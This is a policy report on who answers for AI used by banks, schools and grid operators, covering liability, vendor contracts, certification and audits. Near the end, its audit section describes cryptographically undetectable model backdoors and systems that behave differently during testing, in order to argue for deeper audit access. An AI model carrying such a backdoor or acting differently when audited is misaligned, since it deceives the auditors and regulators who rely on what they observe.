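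MAS guidelines are not legally binding, but how well an institution follows them can affect MAS's assessment of its risk. They therefore carry more weight than SR 26-2, since American examiners have promised not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. International practice may move in the same direction. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, consulted on 12 "sound practices" for senior managers, as reported in Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026).

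### What follows a breach

Supervisors often respond first by ordering a firm to change something. Such an order could cost a lender more than a fine if it had to go two months without its credit model. American bank regulators can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and the FCA can bar a firm from taking on new business. Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority can require corrections or take a system off the market.

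Fines usually fall on the institution. They deter best when they exceed what the institution saved by neglecting its duty, but they do not by themselves compensate anyone.

Private claims can provide compensation, but unevenly. An American applicant can sue a lender under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for actual losses and punitive damages of up to $10,000. The GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage from unlawful use of their data, including distress. The AI Act lets people complain to an authority but creates no right to compensation. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made claims over AI easier to prove. The US Supreme Court decided in 2002 that pupils and parents cannot sue under FERPA.

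Personal sanctions include fines, bans from the industry and, for crimes, prison. Staff may also lose their jobs or bonuses without any regulator taking part.

### Sanctions against named people

Authorities have rarely punished a named person over an automated system, and the clearest cases do not concern modern AI. *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, by the finance director recruiter FD Capital, found no enforcement case that settles what a senior manager must do to oversee AI. It quotes the FCA's David Geale, who told the Treasury Committee that individuals are "on the hook" for harm from AI.

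The closest British precedent is the failed computer migration at the bank TSB, which moved its customers' data to a new system in April 2018. Many customers could not use their accounts, some for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer, £81,620. Abarca had accepted a supplier's assurances that it was ready without properly checking them. The same reasoning could apply to an executive who accepts an AI vendor's test results unread, because the fine did not depend on Abarca having written the software or understood every part of it.

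Intent makes personal liability much easier to establish. The American trader Michael Coscia commissioned a program to move prices by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone could fill them. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2016. By contrast, after Knight Capital's accidental trading losses in 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $12 million and charged no individual.

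After England's algorithmic exam grading failed in August 2020, Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned, and the government replaced the most senior official at the Department for Education. Neither departure was a legal sanction, so officials can lose their posts over an algorithm even when no court has decided who was at fault.

### When many people contribute to one error

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of blaming anyone for a collective result "the problem of many hands". The philosopher Andreas Matthias later argued that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap", because nobody can fully predict or control what they do.

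Suppose a data supplier mixes up two people with the same name, and the credit model refuses a reliable applicant because of the other person's debts. Such mix-ups affect one applicant in 1,000. The validator checked 200 files and found none, but even a careful check of that many files would miss the problem about 82% of the time. The developers followed the supplier's instructions, and the committee relied on the validator. Each of them may have acted reasonably, so an investigation that looks for one guilty person could fail to find anyone at fault.

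An applicant harmed by an error may not need to identify the person at fault, because a legislature can decide in advance who is liable. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. Under the GDPR, if several organisations are responsible for damage from the same unlawful processing, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them, which can then recover a share from the others. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice, and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

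Under the GDPR, a victim must first show a breach, and an organisation still escapes liability if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. But when people cannot get compensation, as is the case for many pupils, it is usually because lawmakers have not created a claim, rather than because too many people were involved.

Liability is harder to justify for something a person could not control. The case for holding a bank liable even then is fairly strong, because it chose the model, profits from it and can spread the cost. If the bank pays $2,000 to one applicant in 1,000 for a wrongful refusal, the cost is $2 per application. An executive cannot spread a fine or a ban, and punishing someone who did everything reasonable gives the next executive no reason to act differently. It may also discourage the adoption of useful tools. Addleshaw Goddard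 says the Treasury Committee appears to have heard evidence that fear of personal liability was holding back adoption.

If managers were excused whenever they did not understand a system, they would benefit from not asking questions. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports the objection that holding managers accountable for AI they do not fully understand is unduly burdensome, but the FCA considers it reasonable to expect some understanding. The FCA has the better argument if it means that managers should understand what the system may do, how it can fail and when to stop it, rather than the mathematics. A manager who cannot find this out can refuse to approve the system.

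It is therefore best to make the institution compensate people whether or not anyone was careless, and to punish individuals only for failures within their control. The reasonable steps test already limits individual punishment in this way. Firms also have a commercial reason to settle who will pay compensation before an agent starts work. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) reports that the Mills Review expects a firm that cannot clearly allocate responsibility for losses caused by another company's agent will probably ask a person to confirm every step of a transaction, which would remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

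## Controlling systems bought from vendors

Regulators fined a TSB executive who had accepted a supplier's assurance that the supplier was ready. Anyone who buys AI can make the same mistake. The buyer remains legally responsible for how the system is used, but the vendor holds the code, training data and test results. If an AI essay marker gives every pupil with dyslexia one mark too few, parents will complain to the school, which cannot inspect the software to find out why.

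Suppliers caused about a third of the technical failures covered by the first annual incident report under DORA, the EU's resilience law for finance, according to Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026). They caused about one in five cyber incidents at euro-area banks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). Neither figure separates AI from other technology.

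### From vetting to exit

Suppose a bank buys a tool that reads payslips and reports each loan applicant's income. The vendor built it on another company's language model. The bank can control the tool in six stages:

1. Vetting. The bank asks for the vendor's test results, the origin of its training data and its accounts, and telephones some existing customers.
2. Contract. The bank secures the rights it will need later, while the vendor still wants the sale.
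3. Acceptance test. The bank tries the tool on its own payslips before any applicant depends on it.
4. Monitoring. Staff check a sample by hand every month.
5. Change notice. The vendor warns the bank before it alters the tool, and the bank repeats the test.
6. Exit. The bank recovers its data and moves to another tool or to manual work.

An inexpensive acceptance test can expose a doubtful claim. Suppose the vendor states that the tool misreads 3% of payslips, and the bank finds eight errors in a sample of 100. If the vendor's figure held for this bank, only about 1% of such samples would contain eight or more errors. The vendor may have been honest but tested clean scans, while the bank's customers send phone photos.

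The contract determines whether anyone can investigate further. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the three federal bank agencies issued in 2023, suggests terms like these:

| Term | Use for the payslip reader |
|---|---|
| Right to audit the vendor and relevant subcontractors | Checking how the vendor measured its 3% |
| Access to data and records | Finding out which version read a disputed payslip |
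| Notice of significant changes | Testing again before the change takes effect |
| Control over subcontracting | Knowing whose language model sees the payslips |
| Access for regulators | Letting an examiner see the same evidence |
| Source code in escrow (held by an outsider) | Keeping the tool running if the vendor goes bankrupt |
| Exit without heavy penalties | Leaving when the tool gets worse |

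Two of these terms need adapting for AI. The guidance lists mergers, new subcontractors and the loss of key staff as examples of significant changes, but not new model versions, so the bank should add those explicitly. Escrow is also less useful for AI, because the vendor's code is of little use without the language model, which belongs to someone else.

The bank should also compare any limit on the vendor's liability with its own possible loss. Suppose the bank pays the vendor $200,000 a year and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If the bank wrongly refuses 1,000 people because of misread payslips and pays them $2,000 each, the vendor would owe at most $200,000 of the $2 million.

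### Vendor models in American banks

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies acknowledge that a bank may not receive the code, data or method behind a vendor's proprietary model, but say that the principles of model risk management still apply. The bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, and have its own staff or an outside party validate it. It should also monitor the model's results and justify any changes it makes to the model to suit its business.

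A bank that buys its credit model from a vendor can check the predictions against past defaults without seeing the code, but it cannot tell whether the developers left a group of borrowers out of the training data unless the vendor tells it.

The payslip reader is outside SR 26-2 because it uses generative AI, but the 2023 guidance still applies because it covers any business arrangement. If a vendor withholds information, the guidance advises the bank to record the gap and find other evidence, add controls or choose another vendor. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group for retail banks, told the White House that banks can struggle to get even part of the information they need about AI models. It blamed a "market power mismatch" between large AI vendors and smaller banks.

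The agencies now want to replace the 2023 guidance. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), their September proposal drops that guidance's lists of factors to consider in contracts and monitoring. Banks would focus on relationships whose disruption could cause a non-trivial breach of law or would be materially likely to cause material financial harm. Examiners would consider a bank's "reasonable judgment", and departing from the guidance would not by itself justify supervisory action. The public can comment until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

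The shorter text suits a large bank with its own procurement lawyers. A small bank loses more, because it can use the old list as a free checklist and show it to a reluctant vendor. The financial test, like SR 26-2's definition of model risk, largely leaves out harm to wrongly refused applicants.

### DORA's contract rules

In the EU, several of these contract terms are compulsory. DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services, and to consider before signing an important one whether they would depend too much on one supplier. Contracts must specify where the vendor will process data, how the firm can recover its data if the vendor fails, and when the firm may terminate. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the firm and its supervisors rights to inspect and audit, and provide for an exit with a transition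 period. (Other services come under new European Banking Authority guidelines, which Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) describes.)

A small bank in Ireland can therefore tell a vendor that the law forbids it to sign a contract without an audit clause, while one in Iowa can only ask for the clause.

Supervisors can also use the registers to see which suppliers the whole sector relies on. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the three EU financial authorities used them to assess each supplier's systemic importance, its role in critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. The authorities then heard objections from the suppliers they had provisionally chosen. On 18 November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical, including Amazon Web Services,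 Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. The others include data centre operators, telecoms companies and specialist financial technology firms, and the authorities update the list annually, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025).

Technology suppliers designated as critical face annual risk analyses, reporting duties and on-site inspections, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. The overseers examine how a company manages its technology risks, not whether its models are accurate. They can impose daily penalties on a company that refuses information or an inspection, but they can only recommend improvements. If the company ignores a recommendation, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using the service, which could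 hurt the banks as much as the supplier. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control the overseers will have over American cloud companies, even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries.

The first list included no specialist AI developers. Officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that such developers were likely to come under direct oversight, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Seyfferth (2026) reports the same expectation in *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen*.

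### Critical third parties in the UK

The United Kingdom has a similar regime, in which the Treasury designates a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then jointly oversee the supplier. The supplier must map the resources behind its important services, test whether it can keep those services running, and report serious incidents to the regulators and the firms it serves. In November 2026 the Treasury designated BlackRock, Bloomberg and three other companies, bringing the number of designated suppliers to nine, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

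Under both regimes, a bank must still do its own checks. A designated supplier can be very resilient and still sell a credit model that performs badly on that bank's customers.

### Suppliers to the power grid

CIP-013 is NERC's supply chain standard for the North American grid. It requires operators of high- and medium-impact systems to have a plan for assessing cybersecurity risks when they buy equipment or software. The plan must deal with six matters:

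- the vendor's notice of security incidents in its products or services
- a coordinated response to those incidents
- notice when a vendor's employee should lose access
- disclosure of known vulnerabilities
- checks that software and patches are genuine and unaltered
- controls on the vendor's remote access

The named CIP Senior Manager must approve the plan at least every 15 months. But the standard does not cover the actual contract terms or whether the vendor keeps to them, nor does it require operators to renegotiate old contracts. An operator can therefore ask for all six, fail to get some and still comply. In September 2025 FERC ordered NERC to strengthen the requirements on identifying, assessing and responding to supplier risks.

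Like NERC's other cybersecurity rules, CIP-013 covers security, not quality, so it would not catch a genuine, unaltered update that makes the switching adviser's proposals worse. The operator could catch such an update through its monthly run of test faults.

In Great Britain, Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) covers quality as well as security. Under this guidance, a company cannot outsource responsibility, and AI involvement does not excuse or mitigate a breach of its licence conditions. Contracts should make liability clear along the supply chain. Users should be able to find out where a product uses AI, how it can fail, which controls it needs and how to recognise a wrong result. These are good questions for a vendor, but the guidance is for buyers and gives them no power to make a vendor answer.

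### Pupils' data in American schools

A school that uses the essay marker sends its pupils' work to a company. FERPA normally requires a parent's consent before a school discloses identifiable records, but it lets the school treat a vendor as a "school official" if three conditions hold. The vendor must do work that the school would otherwise give its own staff. The school must directly control how the vendor uses and keeps the records. The vendor must use the records only for the purpose for which the school shared them, and must not pass them on without authorization.

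These conditions make it hard for a vendor to justify using identifiable essays to train a product for other customers. FERPA's limits do not apply to properly de-identified data, but removing the pupil's name from an essay may not be enough if the pupil wrote about their family. If a vendor passes on records improperly, the US Department of Education can bar the school from giving that vendor access to records for at least five years.

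For children under 13, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act places further duties on the online service itself. The Federal Trade Commission amended the act's rule in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A service now needs separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The commission said disclosing data to train AI is not integral. The service must also have a written security programme and get written assurances from companies that receive the data. The essay marker's vendor would need such an assurance from the company whose language model reads the essays.

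Under the commission's existing advice, a school can consent on parents' behalf if the vendor uses the data only for the school's educational purposes. The commission had proposed writing this into the rule but did not, so schools and vendors still rely on the advice.

### England's product safety standards

In January 2025, England's Department for Education published "expectations" for suppliers of generative AI products to schools, which it reissued as "standards" in January 2026. Topics in the 2025 version include filtering harmful content, alerting staff to risky use, resisting attempts to bypass safeguards, privacy, testing and intellectual property. For example, a supplier should not train a model on pupils' work without permission from the copyright owner, who is usually the pupil.

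The 2026 version added cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation to the topics it covers. A tutoring product should offer hints before full answers and direct pupils who show signs of distress to human help. It should not pose as a person or flatter pupils to keep them online.

The standards are more specific about pupils' safety than FERPA is, but they are not law and do little to show whether a mark is right. A school could buy an essay marker that meets all of them but marks no better than chance, so the blind check by two teachers remains necessary.

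### Los Angeles and the chatbot "Ed"

In March 2024 the Los angeles school district launched Ed, a chatbot meant to guide pupils and parents through grades, attendance and learning materials. The supplier was AllHere, a small company previously known for text messages that encouraged attendance. The contract was worth up to $6 million over five years, and the district paid about half.

In June, less than three months after the launch, AllHere put most of its staff on unpaid leave because of its finances, and the district switched the chatbot off. AllHere filed for bankruptcy that summer. In November, federal prosecutors charged its founder with defrauding investors of almost $10 million. They alleged that the company had claimed revenue of $3.7 million for 2020 when it had earned about $11,000.

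A former AllHere engineer also told The 74, an education news outlet, that the chatbot had broken the district's privacy rules. The engineer said it included pupils' personal details in prompts that didn't need them, shared those details with other companies unnecessarily and processed most requests on servers abroad. This is one former employee's account, but a district with a right to audit could have tested it by inspecting a day's traffic.

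Better vetting might have revealed the vendor's weak finances, though audited accounts and calls to customers don't always expose deliberate fraud. A district can limit the damage from a bad choice by paying in stages and starting with a few schools. It was also easier to do without Ed than it would be to do without an essay-marking system just before grades are due.

### How a buyer becomes a provider

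Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer can take on all the duties of a provider. From December 2027 this will happen with stand-alone systems in three situations:

1. The deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. A group of schools that renames the essay marker after itself would qualify, though its contract can leave the work with the vendor.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system. This means a change that the original provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Retraining the marker on the school's own essays could count, but choosing a setting that the vendor provided should not.
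3. It changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk, as when a school uses an ordinary chatbot to mark exams.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but must cooperate with the new one and supply the necessary information and technical access. This duty does not apply if the original provider had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A school whose teachers ignore such a warning could therefore have to produce full technical documentation for a chatbot it knows almost nothing about. The simplest protection is to read the vendor's description of the intended purpose and forbid staff to use the system for anything else.

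### What model makers must disclose

If the vendor of the essay marker rents its language model from another company, it may know little more about the model than the school does. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build those models into their own systems. The documentation must cover the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, the form and maximum size of its inputs, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. Makers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, and most free, open-source models are exempt.

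Makers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to answer requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

This documentation would help the vendor describe its marker, but it doesn't have to include test results for particular groups or advance warning of a new version. The vendor therefore has to run its own tests for bias against pupils with dyslexia. The school has no right to the documentation, because Article 53 gives that right only to companies that build systems. The school depends on what the vendor passes on in its instructions.

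Article 25 will partly fill the gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A small vendor negotiating with one of the largest AI companies will at least be able to cite a legal duty, although the Act doesn't set the terms.

### Few sellers and small buyers

The American Fintech Council (2026) describes banks that have hundreds or thousands of suppliers but depend on a few cloud and AI companies. If a bank buys AI tools from 12 vendors and nine of those vendors use the same language model, their tools could all fail together, and replacing one vendor with another may not reduce the bank's dependence on that model. DORA's registers help reveal this dependence because they must include important subcontractors behind critical functions. American banks have no such duty,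 but the OCC's framework mentions concentrations among the things a bank may report internally, according to Morrison Foerster.

A bank can ask its vendors to test a backup model in advance. Testing costs money, and the backup may need different instructions and new validation, so it is worthwhile mainly for services the bank cannot do without.

Concentration among vendors also weakens buyers. The OCC (2025) warned that consolidation among suppliers of essential services, including AI, can reduce the pressure on them to offer community banks good products. In September 2026, regulators said that the companies running small banks' main account systems sometimes give the banks little transparency and can disrupt the banks' vetting (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). The agencies issued a statement the same day on supervising some of these services (OCC, 2026,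 *2026 Bulletins*).

Banks want regulators to examine more vendors directly. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 already lets federal agencies examine services that a vendor performs for a bank. The Consumer Bankers Association wants them to use this power more often when vendors refuse information, and the ABA Banking Journal reports that the American Bankers Association also wants more vendors examined. These groups have an interest in shifting work from their members to vendors, but their argument is sound. One examination of a company that serves 500 banks should cost far less than 500 separate reviews, and it is harder for a vendor to refuse information to a federal examiner than to a small customer.

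Shared testing offers similar savings. If a thorough test of the essay marker costs $30,000, 200 school districts would spend $6 million testing it separately, whereas each would pay $150 for a single shared test. Districts should still check a sample of their own essays, because the shared test may not include pupils like theirs and any flaw in it would mislead all 200 districts. The 2023 bank guidance similarly accepts joint vetting if each bank judges the results against its own circumstances.

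Certification would let a vendor prove its quality once for all buyers. In the Consumer Bankers Association's report *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), bank and fintech groups ask regulators to support both standards and certification.

Small institutions can also bargain together, which may give banks an advantage, according to the 2023 guidance. The OCC has asked whether it should help community banks share information on vendors' performance and contract terms, according to Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025). American school districts already have a standard contract on pupil data, the National Data Privacy Agreement. If a vendor accepts the agreement's optional general offer for one district, other districts in the same state can sign up to the same privacy terms without negotiating again.

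Collective purchasing works best for terms that every buyer wants, such as the right to audit or 30 days' notice of a new model. If a vendor still refuses, a school can use the product only where mistakes are easy to correct, for example on homework but not on final grades.

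## Independent audit, certification and inspection

A school that cannot inspect a vendor's essay-marking software might still trust it if an independent assessor has checked it. How much trust the check deserves depends on who chose the assessor, what the assessor could see and what happens after a bad result.

### Four kinds of checker

| Checker | Who appoints it | What it may see | What it can compel |
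|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The institution's board or audit committee | Nearly everything in-house, but a vendor's system only as far as the contract allows | Nothing directly, though it can take a problem to the board |
| External auditor of an AI system | The institution, or a vendor that wants a report to show customers | Whatever the client agrees to | Nothing, though it can refuse to sign a favourable report |
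| Certification body | The organisation that wants the certificate | A sample of documents, staff and sites within the agreed scope | Corrections, as a condition of the certificate |
| Government examiner | A public authority | Whatever the law allows, which for a US bank is nearly all its records | Answers and documents, and often changes to the system |

The firm that audits a bank's annual accounts has stronger rights to information than other external auditors, but its job is to check the accounts, not to check whether the bank's credit model treats applicants properly.

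The government examiner is the only one of the four that the institution cannot dismiss. In the EU, this will usually be a market surveillance authority, which under the AI Act may demand a high-risk system's documentation and the data used to train and test it. The authority may see the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other testing methods have proved insufficient.

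### Conformity assessment under Article 43

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider shows, before sale or use, that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements. Under Article 43, providers of credit scoring, grid safety and education systems do this themselves, with no outside body involved. The vendor of the essay marker would:

1. check that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements
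2. compare the technical documentation with the rules on risk management, data, logging, human oversight and accuracy
3. check that it designed the marker, and will monitor it after sale, in the way the documentation describes
4. sign an EU declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and register the marker in the EU database

The vendor must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. A bank that retrains its credit model every quarter can avoid a repeat by describing the retraining in the first assessment.

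An outside assessor, called a notified body, is needed mainly for biometric systems. Suppose a bank buys software that infers from callers' voices whether they are angry. The ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools but not customers, so the software is legal, though it is classed as high-risk. Its provider may do its own assessment if it fully applies harmonised standards; otherwise it must use a notified body. AI in a regulated product, such as a lift, generally goes through the check that the product's safety law requires.

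Lawmakers limited outside assessment because professional certifiers had little experience with this kind of AI. That concern was reasonable, and the Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other listed uses. For now, self-assessment is riskier for an AI essay marker than for a credit model, because a bank supervisor will probably examine the credit model eventually, whereas nobody may ever examine the essay marker unless a pupil complains.

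### The harmonised standards

A provider that assesses itself needs definite criteria. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 their draft on quality management, prEN 18286, became the first to reach public consultation, and they adopted emergency measures to speed up the work, aiming to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

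A finished standard creates a presumption of compliance only after the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have cited any of the standards for high-risk systems. If they remain late, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which have a similar legal effect.

Without either, a vendor has to decide for itself what level of accuracy is "appropriate". One vendor might sign its declaration after measuring a kappa of 0.65 between its marker and human markers, while another might hold its product back until it reached 0.80.

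### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Vendors can already get certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023. The certification body first reviews the vendor's documents, then checks whether staff follow them. It returns at least once a year and repeats the full audit every three years.

A certificate for an AI management system shows that the organisation has policies, assigned roles, risk assessments and a way of correcting problems. It does not show that any particular product is accurate or fair. For example, a vendor could record that its automated marking tool gives pupils with dyslexia one mark too few, schedule a correction for next year and keep its certificate.

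An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. The standard lets an organisation weigh risks against its own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to the public from a specific system. This is partly why European standards bodies are writing a separate standard on quality management.

A school should read the scope of a vendor's AI management certificate, which may cover the vendor's reading app but not its essay-marking tool. It can also ask for the "statement of applicability", which lists the standard's controls and explains why the vendor left any out. It should check that a national accreditation body has approved the certifier, because certifiers can issue certificates without accreditation. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out the competence that certifiers of AI management systems need.

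### State bank examiners in the United States

American state bank examiners start with how a bank uses AI. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) published its AI framework for these examiners on 16 September 2026, according to CSBS's *Newsroom*. The framework covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed non-bank financial institutions, Targeted News Service reports. It also covers generative AI, which SR 26-2 does not, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

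The questions, documents and risk tiers that Pape describes work best together, because an examiner can use the tier to decide how much to ask and the documents to help check the answers. The table applies this approach to the payslip reader, the generative tool a bank bought to find applicants' incomes. The table's questions are illustrative and do not come from the framework.

| Question | Document to request | How to test the answer |
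|---|---|---|
| Where does the bank use AI? | The inventory | Compare it with the bank's payments to software companies |
| Who approved the payslip reader, and why? | The acceptance test and the minutes of the decision | Check that the test came before the approval |
| How often is it wrong? | The monthly samples | Reread some of the payslips |
| What happened after the vendor's last update? | The change notice and the repeated test | Compare the dates |
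| Who can turn it off? | The policy that names this person | Ask that person how they would do it |

For a chatbot that only gives branch opening hours, the examiner could stop after the first row.

State insurance regulators, including those in Colorado, Pennsylvania and Virginia, are piloting a similar method, according to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026). An insurer first describes how much AI it uses. If the use is very limited or carries little inherent risk, the regulator may ask nothing more, according to the tool's instructions. Otherwise, the answers influence the nature, timing and extent of the examination. Examiners look at who can approve a model, challenge its output or step in when its performance declines, and insurers should be able to prove that their controls work in practice, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance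 Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*.

Starting with the company's own description saves time, but a company that doesn't know about its riskiest system will leave it out. An examiner should therefore check a few of the "limited use" answers against other records.

Examiners can also ask good questions and still fail to act firmly. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared state and federal examiners, who take turns examining many of the same American banks, and found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings about twice as often. The study predates modern AI, and federal agencies have since raised their threshold for criticizing banks. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants them to reverse that change because it could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

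Even a mild examination can have some effect. Banks typically follow guidance such as the OCC's framework for federal examiners closely, according to *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026).

### Ofgem's work on assurance

In June 2026, Ofgem issued a call for input asking British energy companies how they make sure that their AI tools are safe, secure, fair and effective. The answers will help it decide whether current practice is sufficient or companies need more guidance, according to SmartestEnergy's *Ofgem issues call for input on AI* (2026).

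One respondent, the consultancy Frontier Economics (2026), advised against a new assurance regime "before the evidence warrants it", and against universal error rates. It wanted Ofgem to explain what evidence it would expect from companies. It also said that only Ofgem can look for problems across companies that share a model, data source or supplier. If three energy suppliers' debt models all treated the same group of customers badly, each company might see only a few complaints.

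Frontier Economics is right to oppose universal error rates, since a late maintenance forecast and a wrong switching sequence have very different consequences. Its advice to wait for evidence is weaker, because much of that evidence may never reach Ofgem unless some testing or reporting is required.

Ofgem is also setting up a technical sandbox, where companies can test AI under its supervision before live use. Ofgem (2026) proposed in January that energy companies would lead the applications, with technology firms and universities as partners. Taking part in the pilot would be free, and Ofgem would publish the lessons, with safeguards for confidential information. The trade body Energy UK (2026) asked for a clear, narrow focus, at least during the pilot. In June Ofgem decided to run a 12-month pilot, which it aims to start in late autumn 2026, according to Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox*.

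Neither project appears to have published results by early December 2026, and the pilot's full results are unlikely before late 2027. Energy UK's request makes sense, because the sector would learn more from testing one switching tool on thousands of simulated faults than from testing ten tools on a few faults each. But companies volunteer for the sandbox, so the worst tools will probably never enter it.

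In its guidance on ethical AI, Ofgem contrasts AI, which nobody can fully test, with other software, which it says "may be fully tested". The claim about other software is optimistic, because the alarm program that stopped before the 2003 blackout was conventional software with a fault that testing had missed. In practice, both kinds of software require a decision about how much testing is enough.

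### School inspectors

Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, said in June 2025 that its inspectors can consider how a school's use of AI affects pupils, including whether leaders have dealt with the risks. They do not assess AI as a separate topic or evaluate AI tools. An inspector might therefore ask what the head teacher did to check an AI tool that marks essays, but would not check the tool's marks.

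Ofqual can investigate the marking of public exams in England, but it does not regulate homework. The United States has no national school inspectorate, and there is little sign that inspectors elsewhere test marking software. From December 2027, market surveillance authorities in the EU will have the power to test it, but they will need enough staff to use that power.

### How many cases an auditor needs

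Suppose the payslip reader badly misreads 1% of payslips. The chance that an auditor who checks n payslips sees at least one such failure is:

chance = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 100 payslips, it is only 63%. To reach 95%, the auditor needs 299.

These figures assume that the cases are independent and the auditor picks them at random. If the 299 payslips all come from one employer, they may share a layout that the tool reads perfectly. If the bank picks them, it may leave out the blurred photos. The figures also assume that the auditor recognises every failure. An auditor who notices only half of them would need 598 payslips.

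Finding no failures in 299 cases makes a failure rate above 1% unlikely, but it does not rule out failures. A single failure is too little evidence to determine the rate, which might be 0.1% or 5%.

An auditor who knows where failures are concentrated can test far fewer cases. Suppose the essay marker badly undermarks 1% of all essays, and all the undermarked essays are by pupils with dyslexia. If these pupils write 5% of the essays, the marker fails on one in five of theirs. An auditor who samples only their essays needs 14 to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, instead of the 299 needed when sampling from all essays. But the auditor has to know which pupils have dyslexia, and cannot learn this from a vendor that supplies only essays and marks.

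### What outputs alone cannot reveal

An auditor with "black-box" access can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors also need access to the model's internal workings and to material such as its code, training data and documentation.

Auditors with black-box access, who can only query a model, can miss failures they did not think to test for. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest developer can alter a model so that it changes its answer when the input contains a secret signal. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody who only queries the altered model and the original can feasibly find a single input on which they differ. A corrupt contractor could use such a method to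 get chosen applicants past a credit model.

A system may also behave differently during an audit. For years, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they were running. An auditor can make this harder by using records of real decisions, which the logs should contain, instead of a special test account.

Outputs also rarely show the cause of a problem. If the credit model refuses too many applicants from one town, the auditor cannot tell from the refusals alone whether the model uses their address or has learned from bad data. The bank needs to know which, because the two faults have different remedies.

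Black-box access is enough for some important checks, such as comparing approval rates by group or marking essays blind. Fuller access can expose trade secrets and personal data, but auditors can reduce these risks by working on the company's premises and taking away only their findings. An audit used for a serious decision should cover at least the documentation, the training data and the logs.

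### New York City's audit law

The best-studied law requiring audits of automated decisions is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring and promotion. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools for these decisions to get an independent bias audit every year. They must publish a summary of the audit, including how selection rates compare by sex and by race or ethnicity, and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation.

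In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would. They found audit reports from 18 (under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly. An employer can conclude that its recruiters have the final say and so it needs no audit, and it does not have to publish that conclusion. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt, which is the problem the study's title refers to.

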